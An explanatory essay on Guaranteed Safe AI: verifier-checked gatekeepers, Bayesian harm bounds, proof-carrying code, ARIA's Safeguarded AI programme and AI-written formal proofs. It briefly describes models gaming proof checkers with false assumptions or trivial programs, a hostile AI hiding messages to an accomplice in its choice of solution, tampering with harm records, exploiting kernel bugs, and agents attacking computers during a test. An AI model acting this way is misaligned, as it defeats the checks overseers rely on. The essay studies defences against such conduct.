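A fixed driver can hold every future planner to a speed limit because that rule concerns only motor commands. Most of what people want from a safe agent concerns the effects of those commands, in the kitchen or on the road. Guaranteed Safe AI is an attempt to prove properties of those effects without restricting how the agent thinks. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses the name for a family of designs in which the agent can be a neural network that nobody understands. The guarantee comes from three other components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

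### World model, specification and verifier

For each state of the world and each action, the world model $m$ gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the agent observes. The specification $\psi$ gives every pair of a policy $\pi$ and a world model a value between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody is injured. The verifier $V_\psi$ calculates this value, or a range that contains it. If people accept a risk of one in a million, the system passes when

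$$V_\psi(\pi, m) \subseteq [0.999999,\ 1]$$

Dalrymple and colleagues want society to choose the acceptable risk, ideally by collective deliberation.

One way to use the three components is as a gatekeeper:

```
the agent proposes a plan
the verifier uses the world model to check the plan against the specification
if the plan passes:
    carry it out, while a monitor compares events with the world model
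if the plan fails, or events contradict the model:
    hand over to a trusted backup controller
```

This is a gate like Jilk's governor, but its rule can be about consequences, because the world model connects them to actions.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
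| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language that an AI interprets | Standard tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from a template |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Logic, with neural networks to recognise some concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
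| 5 | None, because the rule holds in every possible world | Parts that an AI wrote and people audited | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | A search that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
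| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the chance of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" counts only verifiers at levels 8 to 10 as strong enough, but a high grade for one component doesn't make up for a low grade for another. A level 10 proof about a level 1 world model would only show how the agent behaves in a simulator that nobody understands. The highest world-model grade is for safety rules that can be verified without a world model. The rule "never send the strike command" can hold in every possible world, but if the machine is able to injure people, the rule "nobody is injured" will fail in some of them.

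In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a definition of harm, which they present only as a starting point. Let $d$ be a default utility, meaning how well things would normally turn out for someone. An action harms that person if it leaves them with a utility below $d$ and another action would have led to a better outcome. Suppose a household robot finds its owner on the floor after a fall and carries on vacuuming instead of calling for help. The robot has harmed her if $d$ is the utility of someone who gets help after a fall, but not if $d$ is the utility of someone who falls in an empty house. Someone therefore has to choose $d$ before a verifier can check whether an action is harmful.

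"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" gives eight examples of possible applications, including household robots. Its specification for a household robot lists cleaning, fetching things and moving safely around people, and adds that no harm should come to humans. This describes what people want, but nobody could verify it as written. The specification for translating computer programs is much closer to a formal one, since the new program must do the same as the old one and must not contain certain kinds of security flaw.

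### A battery on the electricity grid

Balancing an electricity grid falls somewhere between these two cases. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British research programme, Ammann describes it as a task that requires quantitative guarantees and could bring benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year. A small invented example shows how the parts would fit together.

An AI buys and sells electricity using a large battery. The battery must also cover any sudden shortfall in supply until a gas turbine starts. In the world model, the shortfall never exceeds 600 megawatts (MW), and the turbine starts within 10 minutes and can then supply 600 MW. The specification is that no customer loses power. Covering a 600 MW shortfall for 10 minutes takes 100 megawatt-hours (MWh), so the battery must hold at least that much whenever the turbine is off.

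At the start of each minute, the AI proposes to sell $s$ megawatts. If the battery holds $c$ megawatt-hours, the gatekeeper permits the sale only if

$$c - \frac{s + 600}{60} \ge 100$$

The fraction is the most energy that the sale and the worst shortfall could use in a minute. With 115 MWh in the battery, the AI may sell 240 MW, because at least 101 MWh will be left. With 112 MWh, the same sale could leave only 98 MWh, so the gatekeeper blocks it. The backup controller then stops all sales and starts the turbine, and the battery still holds enough energy to last until the turbine is running.

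The certificate for this system is the function $B(c) = 100 - c$. It is never positive while the AI is in charge, and always positive when the battery is empty. Anyone who accepts the world model can check both facts in a minute. A real grid has thousands of variables, so writing such a function by hand would be impractical. Ammann's thesis proposes training neural networks to serve as certificates, because checking a certificate can be far easier than finding one.

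The monitor checks whether the world still fits the model. Suppose two power stations fail together and the shortfall reaches 900 MW. The monitor detects this at once, but 100 MWh lasts less than seven minutes at that rate, and the turbine couldn't cover the whole shortfall anyway. The backup controller would have to disconnect some customers to keep the rest supplied. A monitor can show that a guarantee no longer applies, but somebody must already have planned a safe response to that particular failure.

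### Putting uncertainty into the guarantee

If the engineers know only that the turbine takes between 8 and 12 minutes to start, the world model can include all the times in that range, without giving their probabilities. The verifier must then confirm that the plan is safe for all of them. The reserve rises from 100 to 120 MWh, which leaves the AI 20 MWh less to trade with.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people in the same way. They doubt that anyone can build an accurate and readable model of human behaviour, so their model would allow each person a range of behaviours, and the proof would have to cover all of them. This works quite well for a grid, because the total demand of a million households varies within fairly narrow limits. For a robot in one kitchen, the range has to include a child running under a pan of hot soup. If the model allows this at any moment, the robot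 may have no provably safe plan except never to lift the pan.

Some uncertainty does come with probabilities. If the world model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ in each step, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in the world for $n$ steps with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With an error rate of one in a million per minute, the probability of no error is 99.86% over a day but only 59% over a year. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an agent for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. Each certificate then covers a shorter period, but the risk over the year stays the same unless the new checks use new evidence about the model.

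### The most cautious plausible theory

Engineers may also have several rival theories and not know which is right. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) derive an upper limit on the probability of harm in this case. They imagine a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, and use the prediction of the most worried member whose theory is still plausible. If they averaged the members' predictions instead, the majority could outvote the one person who correctly foresees a disaster. They exclude implausible theories because some theory predicts disaster from almost anything.

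List the theories in order of their probabilities given the data so far, $p_1 \ge p_2 \ge \dots$, and keep theory number $n$ if

$$p_n \ge \alpha\,(p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n)$$

where $\alpha$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. Let $K$ be the set of theories kept, $\tau^*$ the true theory and $P(\tau^*)$ its probability before any data arrived. If $\alpha < \delta\,P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every time and for every proposed action,

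$$P(\text{harm} \mid \tau^*) \;\le\; \max_{\tau \in K} P(\text{harm} \mid \tau)$$

The proof uses the fact that $1/p^*$, where $p^*$ is the current probability of the true theory, never rises on average as data come in. The chance that $1/p^*$ ever grows by a factor of $1/\delta$ is therefore at most $\delta$. Otherwise, $p^*$ stays at or above $\delta\,P(\tau^*)$, which is more than $\alpha$, so the true theory stays in $K$.

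Suppose a household robot considers leaving a pan on the hob while it answers the door. Four theories about the pan started out equally probable. Their probabilities are now 70%, 25%, 4% and 1%, and the chance of a fire under each is 0.1%, 1%, 20% and 90% respectively.

| $\alpha$ | Theories kept | Limit on the chance of fire | Minimum chance that the limits always hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | First two | 1% | 60% |
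| 0.02 | First three | 20% | 92% |
| 0.005 | All four | 90% | 98% |

The average prediction is about a 2% chance of fire. A robot that must use a reliable upper limit has to act as if a fire were far more likely, so it will leave the pan much less often.

The theorem requires the list to include the true theory with a probability above zero. It also requires exact probabilities, which are usually impossible to calculate. People must also have specified harm in some form, and the data must contain information about it, which Bengio and colleagues leave to future work. They prove another version for independent samples from a fixed distribution. In that version, after enough data, it is sufficient to consult the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm, but the proof doesn't establish how much data is enough.

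They tested their method on a game with 10 actions and 1,024 equally probable theories about the rewards. An unusually high reward made the game explode, which counted as harm. To be 90% sure of the limit in this game, $\alpha$ must be below about one in 10,000. Over 10,000 rounds at each setting, a low $\alpha$ prevented most explosions by rejecting almost every action, so the agent earned little. A high $\alpha$ rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the method did about as well as averaging the theories' predictions, so the experiment gives little reason to expect it to find a better compromise between safety and reward than averaging does, even with only 1,024 theories.

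Small risks also add up, as they do with other gates that check one action at a time. When the game allowed any action with up to a 10% chance of an explosion, even a gate that used the true theory let many explosions happen.

The method has an advantage when sensors might fail. One theory may predict when harm occurs and another when the system records harm, much like BoMAI's rival models of its reward. Data can't distinguish the two theories while the recording works. An average over theories could give most weight to the wrong one, but for a small enough $\alpha$ the set $K$ very probably contains both. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the gate can block the first attempt to tamper.

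Bengio and colleagues list the effect of approximation errors as an open problem. In practice, a neural network would have to estimate these probabilities, and an agent could exploit the network's mistakes, as it could with Scientist AI.

### Is proof the only path?

In *Provably safe systems*, published eight months before Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, physicist Max Tegmark and computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue that mathematical proof is the only path to controllable AGI. They propose "provable contracts", which are secure hardware that checks a proof before it allows a drone to fly, a machine to print DNA or a chip to run a program.

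Tegmark and Omohundro start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every model of some axioms can be proved from those axioms. They conclude that, since computers have finitely many states, there must be a way to violate any safety property that has no proof. A powerful and hostile AI may find that way.

A "model" in this theorem is any situation that fits the axioms, whether or not it is real. If the axioms leave out how slippery the kitchen floor is, they fit a situation in which the robot slips, and therefore can't be used to prove that it stays upright. The actual floor may be dry, so the lack of a proof shows only that an accident is consistent with the axioms. The argument does work for a finite computer that the axioms describe completely, though the proof may be far too long for anyone to find.

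Tegmark and Omohundro accept that a system could be safe without anyone having a proof of it, but argue that people would then have to rely on evidence, which a clever adversary can manipulate. This is a good reason to want proofs where possible, but it doesn't show that every other method must fail.

They also expect that, under their plan, most powerful AI systems in use would not be neural networks, because a network's workings are too messy to verify. A network would learn a task, and other AI tools would then turn what it had learned into ordinary code with a proof. They expect no loss of performance, because they think neural networks are strong at learning rather than at running what they have learned.

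Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing Python programs, doubts this in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). He expects explicit software to remain worse than machine learning at what machine learning does best. *Provably safe systems* gives no example of a network as capable as a language model being converted this way. If the conversion fails, this plan gives up much more capability than a gatekeeper, which leaves the network in place and checks only its proposals.

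### DNA machines and drones

Tegmark and Omohundro want to protect DNA synthesis machines, among other systems. They imagine biochemical design software that produces only designs that are "provably safe for humans". Andrew Dickson, a critic of such proposals, objects that proofs are about symbols, which would have to describe a human body in enormous detail. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated, and a virus may take years to do its damage. Hatfield-Dodds says the proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

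Omohundro replies that the machine was never meant to work out which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the machine would provably print only those. Nora Ammann, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, suggests a rule between these two approaches. She argues that to show a virus can't infect people, one needs to check only that none of its proteins could help it enter a human cell.

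| Rule for the machine | What people must establish | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Print only what is provably harmless | How a sequence affects the whole body | Anything too complicated to analyse |
| Print nothing that might help a virus enter human cells | How its proteins interact with those on the surface of cells | Some useful gene therapies |
| Print only approved sequences | That the board judged each one correctly | Every harmless sequence still waiting for approval |

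Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds are right about the first rule. Ammann accepts that the second is also too hard at present, and it wouldn't cover sequences that do harm in some other way. The third is feasible because comparing a sequence with a list requires no biology. It is still useful, since no AI can persuade the machine to make an exception. But the proof doesn't show whether the approved sequences are safe, and a researcher with a new idea has to wait for the board.

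Dickson's other main example is drones. He points out that no drone or other physical machine today comes with a proof that it can't crash or hurt anyone. When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers had verified that certain faults in its software could not make it fail. They had proved nothing about the landing as a whole, and according to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk in a Mars mission.

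Omohundro answers that engineers, like programmers, can design a machine with the proof in mind, using the models and safety margins that every branch of engineering already has. One rule might be that a drone never flies over a stadium. As with the corridor robot, the proof needs only limits on a few quantities, such as the error in the drone's position reading and the distance a gust can carry it. But proving that the drone follows this rule wouldn't protect someone standing under it elsewhere if a motor failed.

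The two sides disagree less about what can be proved than their language suggests. Dickson expects guarantees about simplified models over short periods, and Omohundro's examples are mostly of that kind. They disagree more about whether such guarantees would protect people from a very capable AI, which could do damage using a machine that nobody had redesigned.

Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the DNA machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann proposes attaching the proof to the machine cryptographically and using tamper-resistant hardware. This makes cheating harder, but somebody still has to inspect the hardware.

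### Has the problem only moved?

Hatfield-Dodds makes two broader objections. One is that even a small modern network, with a few billion parameters, is far too large to verify. Ammann largely agrees but replies that Guaranteed Safe AI doesn't try to prove anything about the network's parameters. The verifier examines the agent's plans, and any networks in the world model would be small.

His other, more serious objection is that proving a plan safe according to a world model and a specification only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time working out directly which threats concern them and why.

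Ammann and her co-authors reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least requires writing them down. Writing assumptions down helps people check them, but how much depends on the assumption. Engineers can compare "the shortfall never exceeds 600 MW" with decades of records, but translating "the conversation will not harm the user" into logic makes it no easier to check.

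Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then accurate models of the world must be possible. But that isn't enough for verification, because the AI's model may consist of billions of numbers that nobody can read. A guarantee also requires a model that is right about every plan the verifier approves, not just the one plan an attacker needs.

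The replies show that the approach gives up a lot of capability. Ammann does not recommend it for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. She also does not recommend it for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She thinks it suits areas that scientists understand well, such as power grids and supply chains. Each verified application would be narrow, but she expects the method for producing them to work in many areas and the tools to make each new one cheaper to produce.

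A collection of verified applications could be very useful without being a general agent. The battery's gatekeeper can supervise an AI of any intelligence, but only while the AI trades electricity. If someone asks the same AI to comfort a customer whose power has failed, the gatekeeper has no world model for the conversation and must either block the AI's replies or let them through unchecked.

Ammann's remedy for hidden messages narrows the range of tasks further. If 1,024 different trading schedules pass the check, a hostile AI can use its choice among them to send 10 bits of information to an accomplice. She suggests asking for a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI can then either give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. This could work for a mathematical problem with a single answer, but not for a task like tidying a kitchen, which can be done acceptably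 in many ways.

### The change of course at ARIA

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding the largest test of these ideas described here, the Safeguarded AI programme. It has £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Under its founding director, David Dalrymple, the programme set out in 2024 to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Success was meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

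The original plan had three technical areas: building the tools, training AI systems to use them, and applying both to real problems. The University of Oxford (2025) described one early application that uses probabilistic models of business processes to obtain quantitative guarantees for AI systems that work with them.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the second phase of Technical Area 2, the part about training, shortly before applications closed. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that general models would soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway, which made a dedicated team much less valuable. After he told colleagues that he would probably not select any of the applicants, ARIA's technology chief asked why they didn't cancel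 the phase immediately, and they agreed to do so.

ARIA had set aside £18 million for training but moved it to the tools. Dalrymple later became the programme's technical advisor, as ARIA announced on its *Safeguarded AI* page, and Ammann took over as director.

In her thesis of May 2026, Ammann says another reason for changing direction is that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme therefore aims to make society more resilient to AI, starting with cybersecurity. She argues that work on cybersecurity is urgent because AI is getting better at attacking computers, and that its prospects are unusually good. In an earlier American military programme called HACMS, verified components such as seL4 withstood attacks by expert teams on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. Dalrymple adds that results come faster in information technology.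 His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

ARIA now offers teams between £2.5 million and £3.5 million each to build such components, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. Other teams then use AI tools to try to break into the components. The most recent deadline for proposals was 31 October 2026.

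ARIA stopped funding specialised training because general AI was improving too fast, and its doubts about an international consensus concern politics. Neither is evidence that gatekeepers don't work, and ARIA didn't build one that failed. Faster AI progress also helps with part of the original plan, because finding proofs used to take much of the effort. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

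But the change also postpones the most informative test. A firewall processes exact symbols and interacts mostly with other software, so verifying one requires little of the world modelling that critics consider infeasible. Success in cybersecurity would show that AI can produce large proofs with few resources, which Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds hardly dispute.

In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a letter inviting teams to apply, Ammann writes that getting specifications and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard". Part of the tools budget is for software that helps people write and audit both, for example by finding surprising cases that a specification permits. The thesis also includes plans to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve, and it lists robots in human environments among the possible applications. The programme is due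 to end in late 2027.

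## Checking what an AI produces instead of the AI

ARIA now pays teams to build verified software with AI tools. Nobody has to prove anything about the tools or understand how they work. A language model may write a program by any method, including guesswork, as long as it also produces a proof that the program meets its specification. Separate software then checks the proof. The model keeps all its capabilities, but the check covers only its output, so this design works best when people want nothing else from the AI.

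### Proofs from untrusted suppliers

In the 1990s, the computer scientists George Necula and Peter Lee proposed proof-carrying code for computers that run programs from strangers. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, such as a list of the memory cells that a program may write to. When a program arrives, the computer derives a formula from its code. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy. The supplier attaches a proof of the formula, and the computer checks every step of it. If the proof is valid, the program can run at full speed, with no further checks while it runs.

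Suppose the policy allows writing to cells 0 to 15, and a program writes to cell $i+8$ only after checking that the whole number $i$ is at least 0 and less than 8. The formula is

$$0 \le i < 8 \;\Rightarrow\; 0 \le i+8 \le 15$$

which takes a line or two to prove. If someone alters the program so that it also accepts $i = 8$, the formula changes with it. The new formula is false, because the program could write to cell 16, so no valid proof of it exists. The owner doesn't need to know who supplied the program or whether they are honest, so the supplier can just as well be an AI. The installer that demands a proof with each new planner relies on the same idea.

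Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq extend this to mathematical statements of every kind. Any person or program may write the proof, and a small component called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. Tegmark (2025) says in *Provably Safe AI* that 300 lines of Python are enough to check a proof. One person could read that much code in an afternoon. The system that finds the proof can be huge and unreliable, because the kernel will reject its mistakes.

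Tegmark compares finding a proof to finding a needle in a haystack, which is much harder than recognising the needle once it's found. If a proof has 100 steps and there are ten plausible moves at each, a blind search has $10^{100}$ sequences to consider, but the kernel checks only 100 steps. A language model narrows the search by predicting which moves are promising, but the guarantee doesn't depend on its predictions. Unlike BoMAI's answers, the proof doesn't have to convince a person.

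### An empty list is always in order

Suppose someone asks an AI for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that the output must be in order. This program meets the specification:

```
sort(list):
    return the empty list
```

A program that always returns an empty list meets a specification that only requires the output to be in order, because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order. The proof is very short, and Lean would accept it. Training that rewards accepted proofs would favour this program over a real sorting routine, because it is much easier to verify.

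In the table, each row adds a condition to those above it.

| The output must | Bad output that still passes for the input 3, 1, 3 |
|---|---|
| Be in order | The empty list |
| Have the same length as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| Contain only numbers from the input | 3, 3, 3 |
| Contain each number as often as the input does | None |

The first and last conditions are enough by themselves, since only one list satisfies both. This program always finds it:

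```
sort(list):
    if the list is empty, return it
    set the first number aside and sort the rest
    insert that number before the first larger one, or at the end
```

The proof is by induction on the length of the list. The program sorts the empty list correctly. If it sorts every list of $n$ numbers correctly, it also sorts every list of $n+1$ numbers correctly, because it sorts $n$ of them and then inserts the remaining number at a place that keeps the list in order.

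Even the corrected specification doesn't limit running time, so a program that tries every possible order until it finds the right one also satisfies it. With 20 numbers and a billion attempts per second, that could take 77 years. If speed matters, someone has to think to add a time limit.

Such omissions are harder to notice in long specifications. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced a project to verify all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. SP1 Hypercube still had a bug. Gunton (2026) explains in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the verification established strong security properties for only certain parts of the system.

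### From short functions to whole libraries

Tegmark uses "vericoding" to mean giving an AI a formal specification and getting back a program with a proof. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, collects 12,504 specifications in three languages and tests nine language models on those that passed quality checks. For most tasks, each model had five attempts and received the error messages between attempts.

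| Language | Specifications collected | Solved by the best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 68% | 82% |
| Rust, with the verifier Verus | 2,334 | 31% | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 18% | 27% |

The Lean percentages leave out about 4,000 tasks with weaker specifications. Dafny and Verus fill in many routine steps automatically, while Lean needs more guidance. Bursuc and colleagues think the models did worst in Lean mostly because their Lean training had focused on mathematics rather than programs.

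The models sometimes produced answers that exploited the checker, for instance by including a command to assume something false, from which anything can be proved. The researchers' software rejected such answers automatically. They also inspected a sample of the accepted solutions by hand and found that roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% had been poorly translated from another language. When a specification was too weak, the models sometimes returned a trivial program, as in the sorting example.

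Most of these tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code, but AI systems now verify far larger programs. In the largest project by length of proof, Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic ran the project with Theorem, a formal verification company. According to Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, the proofs total 180 million lines.

The libraries already had fuzzing tests, which feed a program many varied inputs and watch for crashes. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian news site OpenNET, describes how the project turned these tests into specifications. For each one, Claude had to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a failure. A compiled program with 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 lines per instruction. The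 attempt also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

"Never crashes" is a weak specification, since a library that always returned an empty result would satisfy it. This matters less here than in the sorting example, because people had already written the libraries and were using them. For one component, the data compression code in the Linux kernel, Claude proved the stronger property that it follows the published standard.

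Google DeepMind chose a stronger specification for a smaller piece of software. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that its AI agents verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to individual machine instructions. The proof covers a test program for messages between two people rather than Signal's whole software library, according to *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (EconoTimes, 2026). DeepMind also put two old bugs back into a copy of the code, and the system proved both altered versions unsafe, according to *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026).

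Schock reports that the proofs took four weeks and exceeded six million lines, and that people had to review only about 1% of the code. If this means 1% of the proof code, they still had to review about 60,000 lines. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, say in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications and models.

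### Mathematics under formal checking

Formal proofs used to be too laborious for most research mathematics. In September 2026, the blog Computational Complexity discussed the "de Bruijn factor", the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one. The blog's author suspected that the factor was very large in theoretical computer science, and that this was why people had formalised so few of its theorems.

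The length of a formal proof matters much less when an AI writes it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own, wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Andrew Wiles's original proof is 129 pages long. At 45 lines per page, the formal version is more than 2,000 times as long, partly because it also has to prove earlier results that Wiles could cite.

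AI systems have also produced formally checked proofs of new results. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 AI agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians found a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. This settled one of the best-known open problems in mathematics, and Lean has checked the result.

A month later, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT. This is the problem of determining whether $n$ variables can be set to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. A proposed answer is quick to check, but the hypothesis held that finding one takes at least $2^{\delta n}$ steps in the worst case, for some fixed $\delta > 0$. OpenAI's refutation came with a Lean proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow writes in "The Exponential Time Refutation"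 (October 2026).

*A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) presents a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that an internal Claude model discovered and that has also been formalised in Lean. The exponent in the algorithm's running time becomes a vanishing fraction of $n$, the number of variables, as $n$ grows. The algorithm also counts all the solutions. The model was free to search in any way, and requiring a formal proof did not keep it from finding a result that people had failed to find for decades.

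Lean checks only the formal statement, so someone still has to compare that statement with the announced result. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Lean theorem is weaker than the one OpenAI announced. For Anthropic's proof, AI models compared the Lean version with the printed one. Comparing statements can be much less work than reading a proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release in which the reader has to compare 12 statements instead of studying 249 pages.

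### Can smarter systems export more of what they know?

Tegmark's plan to deploy verified software in place of neural networks depends on how much of what a network has learned can be turned into code. He points out that cats can't write code, while people can turn a modest fraction of what they know into code. He conjectures that for neural networks this fraction grows with intelligence. If so, replacing the most capable networks with code would lose the smallest share of what they have learned.

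Progress on verification fits the conjecture. On an older set of 782 Dafny programs, where the model only has to supply the proof, the best success rate rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% about a year later. The often-quoted figure of 96% counts a task as solved if any of several models solved it. The 3-SAT algorithm is stronger evidence, because a model produced a new result in a form that others can check.

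But none of these results measures the fraction of a model's skills that can be turned into verified code. Suppose one model has 1,000 skills and can convert 100 of them, while its successor has 10,000 skills and can convert 500. The successor can convert five times as many skills, but the fraction has fallen from 10% to 5%. Mathematics is also a favourable test, because a mathematical discovery usually already has the form of a statement and a proof.

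A network can also trivially export everything it has learned by writing its parameters into an ordinary program that does the same calculations. The conjecture is interesting only if the exported program comes with a specification that people care about, and nobody can write one for recognising a child in a camera image.

Researchers could test part of the conjecture by asking successive models to replace an image classifier with ordinary code, with no neural network, and measuring how much accuracy is lost. If the loss shrank steadily, Hatfield-Dodds's expectation that such code will remain worse than machine learning would look much weaker. Success at writing programs for given specifications doesn't test that expectation.

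### Bugs outside the proof

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip, a data compression library that ten AI agents wrote and verified. One of its main theorems is that, for any data $d$ smaller than a gigabyte,

$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(d)) = d$$

This would also be true of two functions that return their input unchanged, but lean-zip has other proofs about how the compression works. The tester removed the theorems from the code to hide that it was verified, then had Claude attack it. In 105 million runs, Claude found no memory errors in the verified code.

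It did find two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part that reads archive files, which nobody had proved anything about. A 156-byte file could be labelled as containing several exabytes, and the program crashed trying to reserve that much memory. The other was in Lean's runtime, the software that manages memory for all Lean programs. To store $n$ bytes, it reserved $24 + n$. If $n$ was $2^{64}-1$, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wrapped round to 23. The program could then write far more data than it had room for.

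Proving properties of compiled code, as Anthropic and DeepMind did, removes some of these assumptions. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, points out that people no longer have to trust the compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions. They still have to trust mathematical descriptions of the processor and of how the operating system runs programs, and to assume, as with seL4, that the hardware works.

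The checker can be wrong too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers, that he had produced with AI's help. The proof was invalid, but Lean accepted it because it exploited a bug in the kernel. Lean's developers fixed the bug within an hour of the report, according to skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), the bug allowed a malicious program to get any theorem accepted.

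A second, independently written checker did not have this bug. But Lean's developers warn that a single file can exploit one bug in the kernel and a different one in the other checker. An unreliable prover is unlikely to hit two such bugs by accident, but a capable AI that benefits from getting false proofs accepted might look for them. The prover therefore needs no trust only if the checkers are very good.

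The proof also doesn't cover what the AI does while it works. An unrestricted agent could attack other computers, as OpenAI's agents did during a test in July 2026, and still deliver a valid proof. The agent therefore still needs a gate or an isolated computer. This restriction hardly reduces its ability to find proofs, because finding a proof doesn't require motors, email or an internet connection.

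A proof also doesn't show that the product will do good once people use it. A program proven to open every lock of a certain type could help a locksmith or a burglar. To limit its use to people with a right to enter, the specification would need a formal description of property law and some way to identify the user.

### When the product has to act

Restricting an AI to delivering checked proofs makes it only slightly less useful in mathematics, because people mostly want a correct proof of the right statement. The restriction excludes hunches and promising arguments with gaps, but mathematicians can still read those separately, since a wrong idea in pure mathematics rarely hurts anyone.

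People lose more by requiring proofs in software, and how much they lose depends on how close the program is to its users. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can say exactly what an engine must do, but there is no formula for a comfortable seat. An AI could prove that every button on a screen responds within a tenth of a second, but not that an elderly user will find the right one. If people accepted only programs with complete proofs of correctness, they would lose most of what they see on their screens. If they accepted partial proofs, they would lose much less, but they would have to rely on tests for the rest of the program.

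Koomullil makes a similar distinction for language models. Software can check that an output meets a stated specification, given the model's inputs, but checking that "this diagnosis is correct" would require a formal description of the world.

Tegmark's example of a product that acts is a rocket. He says that if Yoshua Bengio invented a better way to fly to the space station, people would ask him to write the method down as code and then verify it, rather than put him on board to steer. This is plausible for a rocket because engineers know the equations of its motion and can limit the uncertainty in its engines and sensors.

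A kitchen is much harder to model than a rocket's flight, and writing proofs faster doesn't make the world model more complete. A household robot also can't wait for a proof when a pan boils over. It has to choose among programs that the AI verified in advance, or improvise actions that must pass a formally verified check. A robot that may use only verified products also couldn't talk to its owner about her day without a specification for a good reply.
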